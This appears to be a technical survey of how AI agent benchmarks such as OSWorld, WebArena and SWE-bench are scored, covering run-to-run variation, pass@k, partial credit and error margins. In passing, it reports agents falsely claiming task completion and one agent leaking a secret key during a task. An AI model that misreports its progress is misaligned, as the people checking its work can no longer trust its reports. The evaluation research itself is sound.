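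Gan and colleagues used different categories for 102 failures by GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite. The most common was scrolling up and down without finding anything new, at 31.4%. Unfinished exploration and premature answers each accounted for 12.7%, and invalid action formats for 8.8%.

The two studies look more alike if we group all the repetitive behavior. Repeated scrolling, actions and searches, together with navigation loops, make up 44 of the 102 failures (43%) in Gan and colleagues' study. Repeated actions and unproductive replanning make up 56 of the 122 failures (46%) in Dong and colleagues' study. The agents and definitions differ, but both studies suggest that getting stuck is a major cause of failure.

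A simple program could find some of these cases by looking for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. Dong and colleagues propose this but have not tested it, and they warn that it could wrongly flag an agent waiting for a page to load. It would also miss repeated scrolling, because the screen changes each time.

### What a record can't settle

Sometimes the evidence needed to check a verdict no longer exists. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* presents a review that sorted stored runs into passes the evidence supports, failures it supports, and runs it can't decide. If n of N runs are supported passes and u are undecidable, the success rate lies between n/N and (n + u)/N.

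| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the evidence supports | Undecidable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (usefulness and security) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld (tasks using APIs) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB (short web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

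AndroidWorld's range is wide because many records lack the phone's final state. Its percentages are consistent with 82 runs (two agents on each of 41 tasks), of which 13 are supported passes and 41 are undecidable. The reported 61.0% may still be right, since AndroidWorld's checkers could examine the phone during the test, but nobody can now confirm all their verdicts from the stored files. The τ³-retail records are nearly complete and show that the reported score was about 6 points too high.

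A complete record is especially hard to keep when a task is spread across several devices, a case discussed in *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026), because no single application or checker has access to the whole result. Evaluators need evidence from each device and a way to confirm that it all belongs to the same run.

An agent's own account can't fill these gaps. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed that Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed completion on 17 of 97 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55. In the 102 failures that Gan and colleagues examined, seven agents claimed 100% completion in their running notes. Their reviewers used such notes to find the relevant steps but never let them override what had happened on the website.

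When an agent fails a task but records it as complete, its notes may still be partly right. In one run, GPT-5.5 found a driving time to Bridgeport and recorded full progress by the fourth step, but then gave its final answer in an invalid format. Reviewers needed both its actions and its notes to see where the run went wrong.

A record may also confirm that a result is correct without showing how the agent obtained it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) distinguishes the two for agents that come across the target information during a run. To test how well they could trace answers, Sediqin and colleagues inserted the reference value into runs that had looked honest. Their method flagged 36 of 38 cases in which the value had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 in which a program had written it. A person would have to read the program to tell whether it calculated the answer or just printed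 it.

The same caution applies to failures. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of phone agents, marks runs whose trajectories suggest a fault in the app, network or checker. It notes that confirming a checker fault requires separately auditing the evidence the checker used.

### Storage, privacy and leaks

Storage is usually affordable. If each step's screenshot takes half a megabyte, a full OSWorld evaluation with 361 tasks and 100 steps per task would need about 18 gigabytes. Reading the records takes more effort. Kapoor and colleagues collected 2.5 billion tokens of logs from 21,730 runs, or about 115,000 tokens per run, and used a model to help search the logs for four of their nine benchmarks. The runs had cost about $40,000, so repeating them to recover missing evidence would be expensive.

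Screenshots and network traffic can expose private data, particularly on live websites, including passwords, messages and the cookies that keep a user logged in. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) removes such material from its public files or replaces it with hashes, which are codes computed from the original content. Evaluators can use a hash to check that a private file hasn't changed, but they can't rescore a run from it. They can publish more of the record if they use test accounts with invented data.

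Publishing the records can also undermine the benchmark, because a successful trajectory is a worked solution that can leak in the same ways as a public reference file. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving the full records only to independent auditors, but other readers then have to trust the auditors' findings.

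## Why does the same agent pass a task once and fail it the next time?

A complete record shows what an agent did in one run, but the next run of the same task may go differently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report running Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so on roughly 42% it passed some runs and failed others with the same model, scaffold and instruction.

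### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

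Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2 and 1. The software picks the first one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the token with the highest score.

Temperature 0 should therefore produce the same output every time, but the computers that run the model can change the token scores slightly. Computers round long decimals, so the order of an addition can affect the result. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

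An agent's next click can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that attributes the variation to server load. In the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies. People often blame graphics chips, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab's article shows that this isn't the main problem, because a chip that repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times gave the same result each time.

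The lab's remedy is "batch-invariant" software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies matched. The software is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test with a smaller model. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang offer this option. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed it could cut the processing speed of a whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) describes a more efficient method that gets 15% to 324% more work out of the same machines. Evaluators who host a model themselves can remove this source of variation if they accept slower processing, but those who rent one through a commercial service usually can't.

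Setting a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeat, doesn't guarantee the same result either. Hydari and Iqbal point out in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a seed can't keep a webpage unchanged or stop a request from timing out.

Timing can affect the result even when the machine starts from the same snapshot. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, note that standard software takes 2 to 3 seconds between an action and the next screenshot, which happens to give applications time to respond. They built a faster connection that takes 2 to 28 milliseconds. With it, GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialog and received a screenshot taken before the dialog appeared. It asked for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later and found the dialog open. An agent that didn't wait might have repeated the command or tried another menu. Slow-loading applications, described earlier, cause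 the same problem even with the standard delay.

Finally, most tasks allow several plans. An agent could duplicate two slides through a menu, with a keyboard shortcut or by editing the file with a script. The model also writes its plan token by token, so random draws and rounding affect which plan it chooses. Plans still deserve separate study because some are much more likely to work than others.

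### How one early difference changes every later step

Hydari and Iqbal explain that each new screenshot depends on the agent's previous action, so a small difference between runs can affect later steps. Two outputs with different wording may still lead to the same click, but once the clicks differ, the model receives a different screenshot and bases its next action on it.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of the same coding task by the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The agent had to change Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, the agent planned to "search for" the code in one run and to "check" it in the other. In the first run, it then searched only the file where it expected to find the code, put its change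 in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied the code more widely and passed.

This pair of runs doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome, because the agent made many separate choices after it in each run. A better test would restart the agent many times from each version of that token and compare the success rates.

Two runs of the same agent normally diverge early, though. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, two runs at the recommended temperature typically first differed at token 5, about 0.5% of the way through. At temperature 0, they typically first differed at token 56, still near the start.

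On long tasks, an early choice can also use up the steps an agent needs later. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, tested agents on 106 office tasks in self-hosted business software, with partial credit for checkpoints. Most of the tasks took more than 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task about a staff grievance three times. It scored 0 in one run, 0.21 in another, where it stalled partway through, and 0.68 in the third, where it completed nearly everything except one application. The researchers argue that the agent can commit to an unproductive approach, spend 50 steps on it and have too few left to recover.

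Resetting the software before every run doesn't rule out the environment as a cause of different results, because a reset only makes the starting point the same. Pages can still load at different speeds once the run begins.

### How much do scores vary at temperature 0?

The largest measurement comes from coding agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds, each at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They repeated every combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation between full runs, in percentage points.

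| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature: average | Standard deviation | Temperature 0: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 22.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 63.8% | 1.6 |
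| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 35.4% | 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Someone who ran the benchmark once could have reported any score between the best and the worst.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six cases. The standard deviation was higher in four, but ten runs give only a rough estimate, so those increases could be chance. The effect on DeepSWE-preview's average was much clearer, with a drop of 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to get a steadier score would instead have measured a much weaker agent.

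*WatchPoint* (2026), also about coding, ran one model at temperature 0 in two settings that differed only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. On 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one first attempt passed and the other failed. The same happened with a second model on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

### Does a fixed output or a fixed plan help?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this for computer use with three small open models on OSWorld. In one setting, they combined temperature 0 with batch-invariant software, so the same input should always produce the same output. In another, they also had the model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then follow that same plan in every run.

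| Model | Setting | Single-run success | All three runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | Normal | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| | Fixed output | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| | Fixed output and plan | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Normal | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| | Fixed output | 29.0% | 20.5% |
| | Fixed output and plan | 26.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Normal | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| | Fixed output | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| | Fixed output and plan | 31.3% | 21.9% |

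Removing randomness from the output helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS, which each solved about 20 more tasks in all three runs, but hurt Qwen, which solved 20 fewer. All three changes were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt to small changes on the screen, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Even when models were set to give the same output for the same input, every model solved far fewer tasks in all three runs than it solved in an average run. If the setup worked as intended, the remaining differences must have come from what the model saw, such as a clock or a half-loaded window. A computer-use agent receives a new screenshot at every step, so its input has many chances to differ slightly from the last run.

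Holding the plan fixed gave no consistent further gain. It added almost nothing for OpenCUA, removed most of UI-TARS's improvement and returned Qwen to about its normal level. The paper lists a net gain of 14 reliably solved tasks for UI-TARS over the normal setting, but the gain calculated from its percentages is only about 6. A plan written before the first click may be bad, in which case an agent that follows it fails the same way every time.

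Plans based on experience did somewhat better. In another experiment, which used the clarified instructions described earlier, a model compared an agent's successful and failed runs and wrote advice and a plan for the next attempts. After two rounds, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi K2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round, then rose to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude, which often used code, made changes that the advising model couldn't see.

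These gains show that the choice of plan matters, but they overstate what an agent could do in ordinary use because the advising model had access to the checker's results for earlier runs. GPT-5's single-run success also rose from 68.1% to 72.5%, so part of its gain came from solving more tasks rather than solving them more consistently.

### Which tasks are unstable?

An agent usually passes some tasks every time, fails some every time and passes others only sometimes. The size of this last group varies a great deal. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test points (16 scenarios, each with two kinds of simulated user). The table compares these coding agents with the two computer-use agents.

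| Agent and test | Runs per task | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding agent, 128 tasks | 8 | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1, 32 coding test points | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, OSWorld | 10 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 OSWorld tasks | 5 | 84% | 4% | 12% |

In three of the four cases, the unstable tasks are a minority. For GLM-5.1 they are half (16 of 32), although Podivilov and colleagues call them a small set. Podivilov and colleagues chose that model because it was good enough to finish many tasks but inconsistent enough to show variation. Very weak and very strong agents have fewer unstable tasks because they fail or pass most tasks every time. The number of runs also affects the comparison, since more runs give a task more chances to produce a mixed result.

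GPT-6 Astra's row is the best guide to current agents, and it suggests that instability has become rare on OSWorld's fairly short tasks. Only two of the 50 tasks gave mixed results, and the agent passed each in four of five runs. The tests all used the same virtual-machine setup, which removes some differences that other evaluators would encounter.

Longer tasks can still vary widely. On one SaaS-Bench task, an expense reimbursement across three applications, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time, which suggests a problem that retrying would not fix. Shi and colleagues picked this task as an illustration, so its scores probably vary more than usual. Across the whole benchmark, taking the best of three runs raised the average score of the four models they tested by about 8 points.

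An overall score can hide this instability because the changes partly cancel out. GLM-5.1's overall quality score, which combines the formal checks with five ratings by a model judge, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, even though half of the test points gave mixed results. *ComponentBench* (2026), a computer-use test of individual screen controls, ran several agents twice on 278 tasks. The success rate of GPT-5 mini with browser tools differed by 1.4 percentage points between the two runs, or about four tasks. But the published overlap between the two sets of passed tasks implies that the results changed on about 22 tasks, roughly 13 in one direction and 9 in the other. A developer who compares two versions of an agent task by task could easily mistake changes like these for effects of the new version.

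### How to report repeated runs

Two measures describe what happens when an agent attempts each task several times. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose an evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and a task succeeds c times. Then

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)].

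C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 when b is larger than a. For example, if an agent passes a task in three of five runs, there are ten ways to pick two of the five runs. Three of these pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for this task is 0.3. One pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. When k is 1, both measures equal the average success rate.

If we know the probability p that an agent passes a particular task, and the runs are independent, the formulas for that task become 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. Suppose an agent always passes 60% of the tasks, never passes 15%, and passes the remaining 25% half the time:

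| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.5 | 72.5% |
| pass@3 | 0.60 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.5³) | 81.9% |
| pass^3 | 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.5³ | 63.1% |

With more runs, pass@k approaches 85% and pass^k approaches 60%. An agent that always passed the same 72.5% of tasks would score 72.5% on pass@k, pass^k and the average, so the average alone can't distinguish the two agents.

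An evaluator can't calculate pass@3 and pass^3 from the average success rate alone. Putting 72.5% into the formulas as if every task had that chance of success gives a pass@3 of 97.9% and a pass^3 of 38.1%, both far from the correct figures. The evaluator has to calculate each measure for every task separately and then average the results.

The average success rate suits most comparisons between agents because it estimates the share of tasks an agent will complete on the first try. pass@k suits cases where someone can tell which attempt succeeded, such as a programmer with reliable tests. Otherwise, it is only an upper limit on the success rate that choosing among the attempts can achieve. Agent S3's method of choosing among ten attempts raised its score from 62.6% to 69.9%. If those runs are comparable to the ones with a pass@10 of about 78%, the method achieved roughly half of the possible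 gain.

pass^k suits work that an agent repeats without supervision, such as filing the same report every week. It can be much lower than the average. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run and 52.9% at least once in five, but only 15.5% all five times. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

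Pass@k and pass^k are both more sensitive to scoring errors than the average pass rate is. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 5% of failed runs, independently each time. On tasks the agent can never do, pass@10 would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the checker instead wrongly failed 5% of correct runs, a perfect agent would have a pass^10 of only about 60%. Many checkers repeat the same mistake on every run of a task, which makes the effect smaller, but evaluators should still review some of the mixed results before attributing them to the agent.

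## How are task results combined into one number?

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 when measured by the share of tasks it completed, and 54.8% when measured by its average partial score. Even if every verdict is correct, evaluators still have to decide how much credit an unfinished task earns, which tasks count, how much weight each gets, and which runs to report.

### Full completion or partial credit?

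Tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* have 27.25 checkpoints on average. A checkpoint is a condition that the scoring program tests in the final state of the machine, such as the correct amount on an expense claim. The agent can meet the checkpoints in any order. If c_k is 1 when the agent meets checkpoint k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the checkpoint's weight, then

partial score for a task = Σ w_k c_k / Σ w_k.

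The binary score for the task is 1 if the agent meets every checkpoint and 0 if it misses any. The benchmark averages each kind of score over the tasks, so the two headline figures are related:

partial = binary + (1 − binary) × average credit on unfinished tasks.

Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit, on average, on the tasks it didn't complete. The table compares three agents that could send several actions at once.

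| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 5.2 points when only completed tasks count, but trails it by 0.6 points with partial credit. This is because GPT-5.5 got further on the tasks it left unfinished.

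Binary scores are much lower than partial scores because a single missed checkpoint fails the whole task. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, independently, it would complete only 25% of its tasks (0.95²⁷). At 98% per checkpoint, it would complete 58%. A 3-point gain in the partial score would therefore produce a 33-point gain in the binary score.

Mistakes tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads a policy early may miss several checkpoints later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows this on a legal benchmark, although the tasks don't involve operating a screen. The model met 90.8% of the criteria and fully passed 19.1% of the tasks. The tasks had a median of 56 criteria, so it would have fully passed less than 1% of them if its errors were independent.

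Partial credit can make unusable work look nearly finished. An expense claim with one wrong account code may meet most of its checkpoints, but the finance department will still send it back. Similarly, in the test with one falsified number in 38 documents, no checker took off more than 10.7%. Shi and colleagues also warn that weak checks can give a blank template or an unedited original more than 80%. One of their tasks gave credit for the same figures three times, in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. A partial score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did half of the work.

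Neither score covers all the harm an agent can do. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab as asked but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. The benchmark reports such side effects separately, so they don't lower the agent's score.

All-or-nothing scoring can fail to separate agents on hard tasks. None of the agents that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed any OSWorld 2.0 task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, so they all get the same binary score on those tasks. All-or-nothing scoring can also rank a strong agent below weaker ones. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to read emails, pick out the real approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The checker makes a single comparison with a reference file, and it gave one of the leading models a 0 and two weaker models a 1.

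That example is a good reason to give such a task more checkpoints, but it's weak evidence against binary scoring in general. Stronger agents sometimes fail tasks that weaker ones pass, and one task out of 108 moves the overall score by only 0.9 points. Shi and colleagues don't explain what the leading model got wrong. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the task requires an exact final result and penalizes agents that don't check their work, so the 0 may be deserved.

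Binary scores are better for deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised, and partial scores are better for tracking progress on tasks that no agent can finish yet. Shi and colleagues' proposal to make essential facts a hard requirement combines the two. A task keeps its partial score if all the essential facts are right and gets zero otherwise.

Readers often can't tell whether a reported score is binary or partial. Epoch AI charts binary scores for OSWorld 2.0, while Steel.dev, a site that tracks published agent results, ranks agents by partial score because partial scores separate them better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a "first-attempt success rate" of 70.57%, which Steel.dev lists as a partial score. The later Fable 5.1 card supports Steel.dev's reading, since it gives Opus 5 a partial score of 75.4% and a strict pass rate of 39.6% on a repaired version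 of the tasks.

### How many tasks are in the denominator?

Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% can't come from one complete run of 108 tasks, because 20.6% of 108 is about 22.2, not a whole number. It could come from 22 passes out of 107 tasks or 21 out of 102. It could also be an average of four or five full runs, but at about $72 per task, each extra run would have cost nearly $8,000.

Missing results are the more likely explanation. In the same table, every other figure except Opus 4.7's 18.2% matches a whole number of tasks out of 108. The 18.2% would fit 18 passes out of 99. If the nine missing tasks counted as failures, that score would fall to 16.7%. A Stanford database of *OSWORLD 2.0* results also has gaps. It has 1,835 results for 108 tasks under 21 conditions, while a full set would have 2,268.

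Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard has two unexplained entries for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, with scores of 44.33% and 31.43%. By the same arithmetic, these scores match 43 passes out of 97 tasks and 33 out of 105. Counting the missing tasks as failures would lower the scores to 39.8% and 30.6% and shrink the gap from 12.9 points to 9.3. If those counts are right, missing tasks explain less than a third of the difference.

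Evaluators also leave out tasks on purpose. Xie and colleagues accept OSWorld results with or without the eight Google Drive tasks, but ask evaluators to say which set they used. Suppose an agent passes 300 of the other 361 tasks, or 83.1%. Including the eight lowers the score to 81.3% if they all fail to start, and raises it to 83.5% if the agent passes them all.

Scores on WebArena Verified can come from all 812 tasks or from much smaller sets. *WebArena Verified* offers a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, 83% fewer than the full set, and *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of 100 for a preliminary comparison of web agents. A random sample gives a rougher estimate of the full score but isn't biased toward easy or hard tasks. The Hard subset keeps the difficult cases, so its scores should be lower and aren't comparable with scores on the full set.

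*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that practices in an environment before attempting its tasks. The agent completed 35 of the 82 tasks in OSWorld 2.0's "offline" subset, or 42.68%. On all 108 tasks in the full benchmark, it could have scored anywhere from 32.4% to 56.5%, depending on how many of the other 26 it passed. The paper's comparison table is headed "82 tasks", but its scores for Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% binary and 54.8% partial, are the same as those XLANG Lab published in June for the full benchmark.

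The *RSIAgent* result also combines scores from two versions of the agent. Without practice, the agent scored 37.80%, or 31 tasks. Where a task had no completed result after practice, Zhu and colleagues kept the score from before practice. The four-task gain therefore does not come from comparing two full runs, and it could have been larger or smaller if the agent had repeated every task.

### What happens when a task doesn't start?

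A run can crash before the agent has done anything, for example because the virtual machine didn't load. The evaluator can count that run as a failure, drop it or repeat it. Suppose 10 of 108 tasks fail to start, and the agent passes 49 of the remaining 98:

| Treatment of the ten tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 49 / 108 | 45.4% |
| Drop them | 49 / 98 | 50.0% |
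| Repeat them, and the agent passes 5 | 54 / 108 | 50.0% |
| Repeat them, and the agent passes 2 | 51 / 108 | 47.2% |

A second agent that had no setup failures and passed 52 of 108 tasks would score 48.1%. It would rank above the first agent if the evaluator counted the ten tasks as failures and below it if the evaluator dropped them.

Repeating tasks whose setup failed is usually best because it keeps the full set. Dropping them raises the score if they are harder than the rest. The evaluator should repeat a task only until it starts properly, not until the agent passes. Separating setup failures from the agent's own requires the logs described earlier.

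Counting setup failures as zero lowers strong agents' scores more than weak agents'. If setup fails on ten of 108 tasks, an agent that would otherwise score 80% loses 7.4 points, while one that would otherwise score 20% loses 1.9.

Toolathlon tests agents on 108 office and web tasks, which they carry out through software tools rather than a screen. It ran each task three times, for 324 runs per model. Eleven of Claude Opus 4.8's runs and eight of Claude Sonnet 5's produced no record of any action. The public leaderboard counts these runs as failures.

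| | Leaderboard score | Leaderboard score without empty runs | Anthropic's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 73.4% | 74.7% |

Anthropic attributes the whole gap between its scores and the leaderboard's to these empty runs, but they account for only 2.7 of the 3.7 points for Opus 4.8 and 1.8 of the 3.1 for Sonnet 5 (middle column, calculated from the published figures). The remaining point or so for each model is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs.

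Scores also depend on how evaluators count tasks that safety filters interrupt. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever its filters intervened. This reflects the unfinished task a customer would be left with, but it understates what the model could do without the filters. On Toolathlon, another Claude model took over in 11 of 324 runs, and only the four runs that the filters ended outright counted as failures, so the score measures Fable 5.1 with occasional help from a second model.

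### Does every task count equally?

Most benchmarks weight every task equally, so the most common kinds of task affect the score most. Many WebArena tasks share a template and differ only in a name or a date. If a template has many variations, an agent that can do the task gets credit for it many times.

*WebArena Verified* therefore also reports a template average, for which it first averages the tasks within each template and then averages the templates. With G templates, and n_g tasks in template g,

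template average = (1/G) Σ_g (passes in template g / n_g).

An evaluator could do the same with websites or applications. In this invented example with ten tasks, the choice determines which agent ranks first:

| | Number of tasks | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: find the date of an order | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Shop: write a product review | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Forum: publish a post | 2 | 1 | 1 |
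| **Average over tasks** | | **70.0%** | **60.0%** |
| **Average over templates** | | **50.0%** | **66.7%** |
| **Average over sites** | | **62.5%** | **56.3%** |

The template average is better for measuring how many kinds of job an agent can do, but it gives more weight to each task in a template with few tasks. Here, each review task counts three times as much as each order task, so one lucky pass on a review task raises the score more. Averaging over tasks makes sense if the mix of tasks resembles the work users want done.

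The mix of tasks also matters on OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have different strengths. On the 45 tasks that require visual and spatial precision, GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 51.2% and Opus 4.7 has 43.9%. On the six tasks where the agent may need to ask the user something, Opus 4.7 leads 52.0% to 43.1%. If we weight these two groups by number of tasks, GPT-5.5 leads by about 5 points. If we weight them equally, Opus 4.7 leads by just under 1 point.

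Partial scores can be averaged over tasks or over checkpoints. OSWorld 2.0 averages over tasks, so a checkpoint counts for more if its task has few of them. Pooling all 2,943 checkpoints would instead give the most weight to the tasks that the developers divided into the most checkpoints, which may not be the most important tasks.

### Which run gets reported?

An evaluator who runs a benchmark several times can publish the average or only the best result. According to Steel.dev, Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on the offline subset of OSWorld 2.0 is the best of three runs. Anthropic's 70.57% for Claude Opus 5 is the average of five runs on the full benchmark.

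The best score from several runs tends to overstate an agent's true average because it is partly due to luck. If full-run scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of three runs will exceed the true average by about 0.85σ on average, and the best of five by about 1.16σ. If σ is 2 points, those gaps are about 1.7 and 2.3 points. The gap grows with σ, so reporting the best run favors agents whose scores vary more.

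Reporting the best setting is easier to defend than reporting the best of three identical runs, because a customer can select the same setting but can't know in advance which run will go best. For example, Steel.dev lists 72.6% as GPT-6 Astra's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. But if the evaluator tries five levels once each, the highest score will probably still include some luck. The evaluator could remove that bias by choosing the level on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another, or by running the chosen level again and reporting only the new result.

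Readers can introduce the same bias when they quote a leaderboard. Snorkel AI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at both 44.33% and 31.43% with the same settings. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 39.25%, so it ranks first only if readers use the lower Opus 5 score. According to Steel.dev, Meta reported only 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, so a developer's own figure isn't always the highest.

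## How precise is a success rate, and when is a difference real?

Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on OSWorld has a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points. This margin describes how much the score could change if the agent faced 361 new tasks of the same kind. If the agent repeated the same 361 tasks, its score would usually change less.

### The same tasks or new ones?

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the benchmark's own tasks, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider set of similar tasks. Generalized accuracy has the larger margin of error, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

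Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A always gets the same 50 right and model B always gets the same 52 right, so B wins by two every time the test is repeated. But with a new set of 100 questions, each model's score would typically move by about five, so a lead of two is almost no evidence about which model is better in general.

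Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench for publishing error bars that cover only reruns of the same tasks. The criticism is fair if readers take the score as a measure of ability, but a developer who wants to know whether an update broke any of the listed tasks needs the rerun margin. Evaluators should therefore say which question they are answering. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their authority, does this by restricting its statistical claims to its own scenarios.

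*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and the 3.8-point margin for new tasks depends on that assumption. OSWorld's developers didn't draw their tasks at random from everything people do with computers, so the margin covers other tasks that the same team might have written in the same way. The success rate in a particular office could fall well outside it.

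### The standard error and the Wilson interval

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For a success rate s on N independent tasks, with one run each,

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / N).

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, and this distance is the margin of error. If we repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. For a score of 83.5% on 361 tasks, the standard error is 1.95 points and the margin is 3.8. For Opus 4.8's 20.6% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the standard error is 3.9 points and the margin is 7.6.

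This simple interval works badly for small samples and extreme scores because it uses the measured score to estimate the variance. An agent that fails all of ten tasks gets an interval from 0% to 0%, as if ten failures proved that it could never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids this by finding all the true rates that would make the measured score unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

[s + z²/(2N) ± z√(s(1 − s)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

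| Agent and benchmark | Score | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld (361 tasks) | 83.5% | 79.7% to 87.3% | 79.3% to 87.0% |
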